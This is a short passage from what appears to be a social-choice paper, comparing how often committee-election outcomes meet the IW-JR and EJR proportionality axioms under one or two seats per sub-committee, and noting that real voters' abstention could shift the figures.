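With two seats per sub-committee, a group needs 50 voters to have a claim under IW-JR, so only the larger group qualifies. An outcome fails if the smaller group takes both seats in any sub-committee, which is why few outcomes pass. With one seat per sub-committee, only unanimous groups have a claim, so every outcome passes. Base EJR requires a 6–4 split however we divide the seats, and between a fifth and a quarter of outcomes have that split.

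Real voters abstain on some sub-committees and agree with different people on different sub-committees, and either behavior could change these percentages considerably. Measuring the effect would require ballots on which the same people voted for several sub-committees at once, like the 1990 Los Angeles ballots with 28 propositions.
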